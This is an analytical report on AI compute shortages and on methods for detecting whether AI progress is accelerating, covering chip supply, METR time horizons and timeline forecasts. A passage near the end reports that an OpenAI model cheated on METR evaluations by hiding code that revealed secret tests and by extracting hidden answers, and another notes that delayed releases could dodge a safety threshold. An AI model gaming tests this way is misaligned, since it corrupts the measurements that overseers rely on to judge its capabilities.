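Export controls provide a partial natural experiment. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. After the government tightened the rules a year later, Nvidia switched to the H20, which Epoch AI counts as 15% of an H100. The compute in Nvidia's chips for China fell by about two-thirds between the third quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, while its deliveries of other chips doubled.

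At the end of 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek nevertheless released DeepSeek-V3, a model close to the frontier. Josephson reports that its final training run took 2.79 million GPU-hours on H800s, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million on H100s. Many people took this 11-fold difference as proof that a shortage of GPUs hardly matters.

Most of the difference comes from a design choice. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, whereas Llama uses all 405 billion. The ratio of 405 to 37 is also about 11, and the two companies trained on similar amounts of text. Scarcity may have given DeepSeek a stronger reason to choose this design, but it didn't produce the idea. Lohn and Musser had already described trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts models from Google and from a Beijing institute.

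The comparison also counts only the final run. DeepSeek could have finished that run in 58 days with 2,000 H800s, less than 2% of the about 116,000 that Nvidia delivered in 2023. Export controls were never likely to stop a run of that size. They are more likely to limit experiments and sales, which GPU-hours for one successful run don't measure.

We also don't know what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited H100s. Josephson points out that DeepSeek's most valuable methods work best at large scale, so a company with more GPUs could copy them and gain more than DeepSeek did. He expects the controls to slow progress but not stop it, by making the biggest discoveries harder to find and test.

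China remains far behind the United States in computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. DeepSeek-V3 shows that a company can come close to the frontier with a small final training run, but not that it could lead for long that way.

### From silicon wafer to working data centre

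Nvidia designs chips but doesn't manufacture them. Manufacturing starts about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, when the Taiwanese company TSMC prints the circuits onto a silicon wafer and cuts it into dies, the pieces that do the calculations. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced circuits.

The dies need data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so they use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. About eight weeks before shipment, TSMC mounts the dies and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

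The finished chips then go into servers, which need a data centre with enough electricity and cooling. A company that receives its GPUs before its data centre has power can't use them yet.

The number of working GPUs therefore depends on the scarcest input. If the supply of memory grows by 50% while everything else doubles, chip output can grow by only about 50%. The scarcest input also changes as manufacturers expand. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025. After TSMC expanded its packaging lines, memory became the main limit.

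Wafers were less of a problem because phones and PCs use them too, so AI chip designers that needed more could outbid phone makers instead of waiting for a new factory. The four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies, according to Epoch AI.

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* argues that much of the early growth came from this kind of slack, some of which will run out. If AI chips needed twice as many wafers every year and the total supply stayed the same, their share would rise from 12% in 2025 to 96% in 2028. TSMC is adding capacity, so the share won't rise quite that fast, but after a few more doublings AI companies can grow only as fast as the factories do.

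### What is scarcest in late 2026?

Memory is probably the tightest limit on making chips, although every stage is under strain. In May, Epoch AI reported that all three memory makers had effectively sold out and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

Prices support this, since scarce inputs tend to become expensive. Memory rose from about half of the component cost of AI chips at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* reports that Micron's revenue rose 379% in its latest fiscal fourth quarter, though Micron also sells memory for many other products. TSMC's reported price increases are much smaller. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, it may charge up to 20% more for packaging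 and 5 to 10% more for advanced wafers. But TSMC may be charging less than it could in order to keep its customers, so prices are imperfect evidence.

Packaging capacity is in short supply again despite rapid expansion. TSMC could package roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 70,000 at the end of 2025. Industry estimates are over 106,000 for 2026, with a target of 227,000 for 2027. Newer chips also take longer to test. Nvidia's current generation, Blackwell, reportedly needs three to four times as long as the H100's generation, and its successor, Rubin, may need up to seven times as long.

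Wafers are no longer easy to get either. Chen (2026) reported in September, in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, that TSMC's two most advanced processes, one of which Rubin uses, were in short supply. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had told reporters in June, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

Companies that have secured chips still need data centres and power to run them. Tom Brown, who runs compute at Anthropic, said in September that there was a huge shortage of power and labour. In June, builders had reportedly started on only half of the US data centres due to open in 2026. TSMC now sends its own specialists to the United States to check on construction and electricity, according to ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (TSMC sends "scouts" to the US), which suggests TSMC doesn't expect chips always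 to be the limit.

Not every company is short of GPUs. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes start-ups that seem to have rented too many servers and are quietly trying to rent them out. Companies often sign contracts for compute before they know how much they will need. The spare servers are probably few compared with what the leading companies want, and they may be no use for a training run that needs tens of thousands of connected GPUs.

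### Who goes without?

Companies that can't buy enough compute have to choose what to give up. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, to free compute for other work. Anthropic restricted how much customers could use its products after its coding tool became popular, according to *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* (The Indian Express). Fortune (2026) reports that research teams compete for GPUs even at Nvidia.

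Closing a product protects research in the short run, but it gives up revenue that would have paid for more GPUs, so companies can't do it often. They can also rent GPUs from rivals. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Renting moves existing GPUs to whoever will pay the most, which helps the leading companies' supply grow faster than the total.

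Demand seems to be growing faster than supply, at least for running finished models. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the world's estimated inference capacity. Logan Kilpatrick of Google guessed in February that the gap was widening by a "single digit %" every day, in a post quoted in PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead*. He can't have meant that this rate would last, because even at 1% a day the gap would be 38 times as large after a year.

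Measuring new chips by computing power alone may understate how many users they can serve. Running AI agents depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, and newer hardware has improved both. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### How fast is supply growing?

The installed base was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Several measures of its growth are available, and they differ because they measure different things:

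| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Total AI computing capacity, since 2022 | 3.3× |
| New capacity added each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2024 and 2025 | about 4× |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre, since mid-2024 | 2.3× |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies, since March 2023 | about 1.6× |

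These figures all come from Epoch AI. The power figure is from *AI data centers*, and the capital spending figure is calculated from a finding in *Data Insights* that spending quadrupled between GPT-4's release and February 2026. Compute has grown about twice as fast as this spending, partly because newer chips do more calculation per dollar and partly because a bigger share of the budget now goes to AI.

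If new capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will eventually slow to that rate. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in new capacity has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia hadn't recorded any sales of Rubin by July 2026. Deliveries can also be uneven. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped twice as much compute in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

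### Will longer lead times slow it down?

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute would soon grow more slowly even if investors remained enthusiastic. Each tenfold increase forces a company to solve a slower kind of problem:

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
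| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On average, another factor of ten adds about a year. This matters because investors will probably pay for one tenfold expansion at a time, waiting to see what the resulting models earn before deciding on the next, rather than pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. If three such steps take two, three and four years, compute growth slows from 3.2-fold a year during the first to 2.2-fold during the second and 1.8-fold during the third.

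Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. The longer lead times would delay that until about 2035.

Training runs can keep growing at the old rate for a while, because a company can give them a bigger share of its GPUs. If training compute grows by a factor g each year and the company's total by a factor h, the share after t years is

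share = starting share × (g/h)^t

Suppose training starts with 10% of the compute and grows fivefold a year:

| Years | Total grows 2.2× a year | Total grows 3× a year | Total grows 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% | 13% |
| 2 | 52% | 28% | 16% |
| 3 | impossible | 46% | 20% |

In the 2.2-fold case, training would take half of all compute after two years, leaving little for experiments and customers. Epoch AI therefore expected that training compute could grow faster than total compute for only one or two more years.

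But 2.2-fold may be too low, because it measures OpenAI's spending, and a dollar buys more computation each year. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, which would allow many more years of growth. At that rate, the limit would be the world's stock of computing power rather than OpenAI's own. If the leading companies together used a quarter of all AI compute and their use grew fourfold a year while the total grew threefold a year, they would be using all of it in just under five years.

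The predicted slowdown in spending hasn't happened so far. OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of capacity by the end of the year and wants to double that in 2027. It has committed $895.4 billion to compute and chips through 2045, mostly in deals it can't cancel, which suggests it doesn't plan to wait for results before each step. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) takes Anthropic's expansion as evidence that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

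Construction can also go faster than usual. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, when one to two years was normal. Epoch AI says lead times may grow only half as fast as it estimated, but it doesn't expect companies to shorten them enough to prevent a slowdown.

The argument seems stronger for the companies that make chips. A new factory takes four to five years, so a decision in 2026 mainly affects supply after 2030, and TSMC loses a lot if customers don't buy the chips. Sam Altman warned in November that several chipmakers were counting on the same few buyers, including OpenAI, and that nobody could build data centres without limit. TSMC is investing $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 and has about 20 factories under construction, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (TSMC's sales exceed its forecast). TSMC says it is planning cautiously for 2027. If manufacturers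 wait for proof of demand, supply will grow in steps even when AI companies are ready to sign decades-long contracts.

Lost supply may not come back quickly. Gwern thought AI could make up for delays caused by the economy, as long as hardware kept improving. He was much more pessimistic about a war over Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its factories. He noted that hard-drive prices never returned to their old trend after floods in Thailand damaged factories there.

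### Does scarcity make researchers more efficient?

Albergotti suggests that the shortage could help innovation by forcing companies to concentrate on their best ideas. Trask argues in *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* that companies had little reason to remove waste while compute was easy to get. He cites GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but was more capable. Software improvements can also spread immediately, whereas a new generation of GPUs takes years.

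Both examples have other explanations. OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning improved its models more cheaply than another huge pre-training run, so it might have built GPT-5 the same way even with plenty of GPUs. Companies also want efficiency even when compute is abundant. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei as saying that companies put such savings into training smarter models and usually end up spending more.

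GPU shortages also limit the experiments researchers can run to find better methods. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, as Cotra assumed, halving the compute for experiments cuts research output by 29%. Researchers would then have to get 41% more out of each unit of effort to make up the loss. A team that has been careless with its GPUs might manage that once by dropping its worst ideas, but doing it again after a second halving would be much harder.

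## How do forecasters judge whether the trend is still bending upward?

GPUs can take years to reach a data centre after they are ordered, so companies have to guess how capable models will be by then. Forecasters make such guesses by extending past trends, modelling the inputs to research, asking experts, or checking how earlier forecasts are turning out. These methods pick up different signs of acceleration.

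### What each method counts as acceleration

The simplest method is to fit a straight line to past scores, extend it and compare new models' scores with it. If the new scores are further and further above the line, progress has sped up. Forecasters can use this method without knowing why past scores followed a straight line, so it also can't help them foresee when whatever caused the trend will stop.

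Forecasters can also extrapolate revenue, as AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) does. Frontier AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031. If it grew only threefold a year, that would take until 2033. AI Futures Project gives this method some weight, but notes that revenue trends change all the time and that it's unclear how much revenue would indicate human-level AI.

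Models of the inputs start from compute, researchers and the help that researchers get from AI. They can register a slowdown before any score does, for example when chip deliveries fall behind, but only if the assumed link between inputs and progress is right. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a simple version. They want to predict the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than give up using AI for coding. They assume that the speed-up AI gives to coding, minus one, grows exponentially:

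months to go = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is the speed-up today, U the speed-up an Automated Coder would give, and d the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for d, which gives 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028. Other plausible values give quite different answers:

| Speed-up today | Months to go if d is 3.5 | Months to go if d is 5 |
|---|---|---|
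| 1.2 | 23 | 33 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 |

The figure of 1.2 is the top of the range in a METR study. METR thought the study's results were biased downward because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 is the average answer in an April survey of Anthropic's staff, who probably overestimated. These two studies alone move the date by a year or more.

Surveys of experts reveal acceleration only when progress is faster than the experts expected. If they predict human-level AI in 2060 and still say 2060 a year later, progress has matched their expectations, even if they expected it to speed up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, describes a large shift in forecasts. Between 2022 and 2023,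 AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The technology can't have made 13 years' worth of progress in one year, but ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and presumably changed many minds at once.

The last method compares actual progress with an earlier scenario. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, with many numerical predictions for the years to 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) express each result as a percentage of the scenario's pace. If the scenario had a score rising by 20 points in a year and it rose by 13, the pace would be 65%. Their overall result for 2025 was also roughly 65%. But *AI 2027* predicts accelerating progress, so progress could stay at 65% of the scenario's pace and still be speeding up.

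### How long does a change take to show?

Suppose the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has been rising by 14 points a year and the pace suddenly increases by half, to 21. After six months, the index is only 3.5 points higher than it would have been at the old pace.

The scores are too uncertain for such a gap to stand out. In Epoch AI's September data, the four models that set records in 2026 have 90% intervals between 5.1 and 6.4 points wide, or roughly 3 points on each side. A model exactly on the new line would only just clear the old one. About one model in 20 also scores more than 3 points too high by luck, so if ten frontier models came out in a year of steady progress, there would be a 40% chance that at least one seemed to break the trend.

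Fitting a line to several models helps. The standard error of its slope is

s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where s is the standard error of one score (about 1.8 points), t is each model's release date in years and t̄ is their average. The slope becomes more certain as models accumulate, and especially as they cover a longer period. With one new frontier model a month, the change from 14 to 21 would look like this:

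| Months since the change | Gap between the lines, in points | 90% range for the new slope, in points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 5 to 37 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 14 to 28 |
| 9 | 5.3 | 17 to 25 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 18 to 24 |

After six months, the data are still barely consistent with no change. If the pace doubled to 28 points a year, the change would show after about four months.

These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if each model's error were independent, when a flawed benchmark can push up all the newest scores together. A forecaster can get the nine-month precision after six months by assuming that the new line starts where the old one ended, but this rules out a one-off jump, which is often the main alternative explanation.

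Slowdowns are especially hard to identify because the frontier is the highest score so far, which stays flat between records even when progress is normal. From June to the end of August 2026, no model in Epoch AI's data beat Claude Fable 5, although the trend implied a gain of about 3 points. That could have looked like a stall, but by November the top score on Epoch AI's dashboard was well above the old trend.

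### Faster than what?

Even with perfect measurements, forecasters would have to decide which earlier period to compare the present with. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) wanted a rule for when AI has dangerously accelerated AI research, one that outsiders could check and that would fit the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They argue that the baseline has to come from a fixed period, because if it moves forward with the data, a continuous acceleration keeps raising the standard and may never count as a break from the trend.

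Suppose the pace starts at 10 points a year and rises by half every year:

| Year | Points gained | Compared with the year before | Compared with year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | | |
| 1 | 15 | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| 2 | 22.5 | 1.5× | 2.3× |
| 3 | 34 | 1.5× | 3.4× |
| 4 | 51 | 1.5× | 5.1× |

Someone who always compares with the previous year never sees a doubling, even though progress ends up five times as fast.

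Anterola and colleagues propose that a company crosses the threshold when its models improve at least five times as fast as the baseline for at least three months. This is similar to the doubling in Anthropic's policy. Three months at five times the normal pace bring 15 months of progress, 12 more than the trend, and a year at twice the normal pace also gains 12 months.

They tried the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's own version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later, which is a rate of 43.6 points a year. For the baseline they used the rise from 122 for Claude 3 Opus to 138 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or 16.4 points a year. The newer rate is 2.7 times the baseline, so Mythos Preview didn't cross the threshold.

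The same numbers show that a moving baseline can also exaggerate a break. Anthropic's models gained only 7 points in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, or 9.4 points a year. Mythos Preview's pace was 4.7 times the pace in that slow period, close to the threshold. All the scores were read from a chart, so an error of a point or two could push the ratio over the threshold.

A fixed baseline avoids this, but someone still has to choose it. Anterola and colleagues consider two baseline periods, 2018 to 2024, which gives a more precise trend, and 2024 alone, which probably gives a steeper one. They also acknowledge that their rule is backward-looking. Whatever made Mythos Preview better happened before it could help with research, so by the time a model crosses the threshold, the next one may already be improving faster.

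### Have time horizons returned to the old trend?

The time horizon is a more concrete test. It has doubled about every seven months over the long run, but about every four months since 2024. If the faster pace came from scaling up reinforcement learning from almost nothing, growth should slow once reinforcement learning takes a large share of the compute.

Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. Starting from there, three possible histories give:

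| Doubling time | November 2026 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to seven months at once | 17 hours | 57 hours |
| Lengthens gradually from four to seven months during 2026 | 27 hours | 90 hours |
| Stays at four months | 43 hours | 340 hours |

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 with a new set of tasks, some much longer than before. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. According to figures from The Information cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could do tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time was roughly 3.6 months.

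These figures are second-hand, and "about a working week" is vague. If it means 40 hours, it is closest to the history with no slowdown, and more than twice what an immediate return to seven months would have produced. That makes an immediate return unlikely.

A gradual slowdown is much harder to rule out. The difference between 27 and 40 hours is smaller than the usual uncertainty in METR's estimates, and the starting value for Opus 4.5 could be off by a factor of two. By November 2027, the forecasts for a gradual slowdown and a steady four-month pace would differ almost fourfold, which should be enough to distinguish them if the tests can still measure such long tasks.

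The earlier gains would remain even if growth returned to the old pace of doubling every seven months. After two years of doubling every four months, the time horizon is about six times as long as it would have been at the old pace, which would need another 18 months to make up the difference.

### Forecasts that keep getting shorter

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2029. He had moved it to mid-2028 by April 2026, and to November 2027 by August.

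*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the first revision. METR's new task suite showed a faster trend, and newer models had continued it, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he also changed his requirement for an Automated Coder, from an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years to the same rate on tasks that take one year. At a four-month doubling time, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Perhaps a third of the revision therefore came from a different view of what the job requires.

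By August the group was combining three methods, based on time horizons, the speed-up in coding and revenue. The methods gave similar dates, but the forecasters still disagreed with each other. Lifland's median date for the arrival of the Automated Coder was January 2030, more than two years after Kokotajlo's. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

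The biggest revision came on 10 November, in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI had made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. (That is roughly METR's pace of 2 divided by the 1.2 that other factors would have produced.) All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. They used several methods:

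| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their model that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's research taste (its judgement about what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the levels of automation that Anthropic reports | late 2027 |
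| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on data from one company, and several depend on a single METR report, much of which is redacted. If the true speed-up was nearer the low end of METR's range, many of the estimates would move back at the same time.

The earliest date is the least convincing. Three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate therefore means relying on unlikely runs in which several assumptions are extreme at once. This is reasonable if the model was right and the world turned out to be unusual. But if the model was wrong about how AI speeds up research, those runs may match the present for the wrong reasons and be a poor guide to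 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but couldn't reach a strong conclusion.

Adding the condition that the speed-up was 1.2 in May moves the predicted dates later, because the runs that fit both figures tend to show slower growth.

Ryan Greenblatt was also surprised. Mowshowitz notes that he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. A year earlier, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) had argued that progress in 2025 hadn't been unusually fast, so full automation of AI research before 2028 would probably take a trend-breaking breakthrough. If METR is right, something like that break in the trend may have happened without an obvious breakthrough.

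### Who has been right so far?

Forecasts of human-level AI are still almost impossible to check, because none of the dates that matter has arrived. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. For now, forecasters can be graded only on intermediate predictions, such as benchmark scores and revenue.

Most people's forecasts of recent AI progress have been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked quite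 well. His own forecasts from March 2025 were too low.

This is useful evidence against dismissing the fast forecasts, but 18 months of rapid progress is a single test. Anyone who habitually predicts fast progress will look accurate after a fast period. To tell whether the company leaders have good judgement or are just optimistic, we would also need to see how their forecasts hold up in a slow period.

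Grades of *AI 2027*'s predictions have moved in the same direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace, then raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. In August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70 to 90%. These figures depend on how the predictions are combined. For 2025, averaging within categories first gave 58 to 66%, whereas treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Some of the change since February could therefore reflect which results were available.

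In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI systems go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Counting from April 2025, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 at 65% of the scenario's pace, and from June 2027 to September 2028 at 80%. By November, the AI Futures Project thought that AI's contribution to research at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. Both assessments can be right, since a scenario can overestimate benchmark scores and underestimate how much a given score helps research. Whether progress is on track for *AI 2027* therefore depends on which measure is used.

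Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make predictions and can revise them at any time, have shifted even further than those in the expert surveys. In 2020 its forecasters expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually defined as an AI that can do most things people can) in about 50 years. According to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), by early 2026 they gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The expected date moved nearly 40 years earlier in six years, so at least one of the two forecasts was badly wrong.

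### Why do the forecasts differ so much?

Forecasters often predict different things. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that could outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation requires businesses to replace people, which may take longer, but a 69-year gap is hard to explain that way. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a question can also shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

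The forecasts also differ in their conditions. The AI Futures Project predicts what would happen if companies went as fast as technically possible. Most surveys and Metaculus questions are about what will actually happen, so the answers should allow for wars, regulation and deliberate delays. Suppose a forecaster thinks the Automated Coder would arrive in November 2027 at full speed, but sees an even chance of a two-year pause first. Their unconditional forecast would be considerably later, even though their view of the technology is the same.

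Forecasters disagree most about how much they can learn from benchmarks. Kokotajlo and colleagues call METR's time horizon the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding, despite its flaws. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks it is almost no help in predicting whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He objects that a program can score all the tasks, which rules out most work that needs judgement, and that few of the tasks have penalties for mistakes. He also thinks METR used times from too few people, and that those people were too close to its own circle.

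Unusually slow testers would make every time horizon too long but leave the doubling time unchanged. Using tasks that don't test judgement is a more serious problem for forecasts, because the trend on checkable tasks could continue for years while models' ability to choose good research directions improved slowly.

METR's November tests support that worry. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are too early to show how fast models are improving at such tasks, which forecasters need to know if they expect research taste to keep growing in a straight line.

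Differences in definitions, conditions and benchmarks don't fully explain why forecasters disagree. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training in the same organisation still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

### Tests that run out

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it can do. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could hardly put an upper limit on its ability. Lee points out that the interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. At a four-month doubling time, the two ends are 15 months of progress apart.

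Longer tasks solve this problem but bring others. METR can't easily pay people to spend weeks on each task, so it has to estimate how long many of the tasks would take. A new task suite also makes results harder to compare with earlier ones, because a change in the tasks can look like a change in the models, as it did in January. To compare rates of progress fairly, METR has to run old models on the new tasks, but old models fail nearly all of the long ones.

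Cheating by models also makes the scores less reliable. METR (2026) found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR concluded that the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

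How METR counts cheating can distort a trend as well as a single score. Suppose two successive models each solve 60% of a set of tasks honestly, but the second also passes another 15% by cheating. The second model seems better if METR counts the cheating as success, but no better if METR counts it as failure, even though it might have solved some of those tasks honestly had it tried. METR's choice therefore affects how steep the curve looks whenever the rate of cheating changes.

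Open-ended measures may avoid some of these limits. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent would achieve more. In METR's experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

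Acceleration would show up as a shorter doubling time for this budget, and the measure has no maximum score. But the task gets harder as people use up the easy improvements, and METR based the human cost on an AI model's estimates and interviews with just two contributors. Fitting a trend will take several more generations of models.

### Reading a trend through a pause

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training or held back models in 2026. At 14 points a year, a two-week halt to all progress would reduce the ECI's gain by about half a point, and a six-week halt would reduce it by 1.6 points. Neither reduction would be visible in the scores. But if the leading companies lost six weeks in every half-year, the pace would fall to about 11 points a year, and after roughly a year the data would show a slowdown unrelated to the limits of deep learning.

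The end of a pause can also look like acceleration. If a company stops its large training runs but its researchers keep testing ideas, its next model will contain the improvements they found in the meantime. Anyone who fits a trend line starting in the middle of the pause will overestimate the pace of progress.

Delaying a release has a similar effect on tests that use release dates. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's score three months later, the same 16 points would have taken 225 days instead of 134, and the pace would have been only 1.6 times the baseline. Anterola and colleagues warn that a company could avoid their threshold this way, so they would prefer to use the date each model becomes available internally. Companies don't always publish those dates, so outside auditors might have to check them.

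Pauses also make forecasts harder to grade. The AI Futures Project used its November forecast to argue that companies should pause or slow down. If companies do, and no Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, that won't show whether the date was far too early, as critics thought, because the forecast assumed no such slowdown. Forecasters could reduce this problem by also predicting earlier results that depend less on what companies decide to release, such as how much a model improves per month of actual training and research.
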